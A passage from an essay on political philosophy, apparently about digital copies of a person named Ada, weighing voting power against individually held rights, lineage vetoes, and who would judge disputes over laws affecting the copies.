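Even perfectly secure rights would not answer Christiano's argument for an equal say, because they protect a copy's interests but give no weight to her political judgement. Bradley and Saad made a similar point about the welfare officer who was supposed to look after Emma.

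The town could give the copies a little power, only to defend their rights. No law could weaken those rights unless a majority of the copies in each affected lineage agreed. Ada's first copy would have this veto as soon as she woke, and 8,999 more copies would not strengthen it, so the veto would give Ada no reason to make them. She could still make obedient copies to outvote others in her lineage who refused to give up their rights. Some rights would therefore have to belong to each copy individually, so that neither the other Adas nor the neighbours could take them away.

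Someone would also have to decide which laws affected the copies' rights. The Adas might claim that a higher electricity price threatened their lives, while the neighbours might describe a plan to cut off the computing centre as routine maintenance. If the neighbours chose all the judges, the judges could rule that such a plan didn't affect the copies' rights, and the copies would be unable to veto it.
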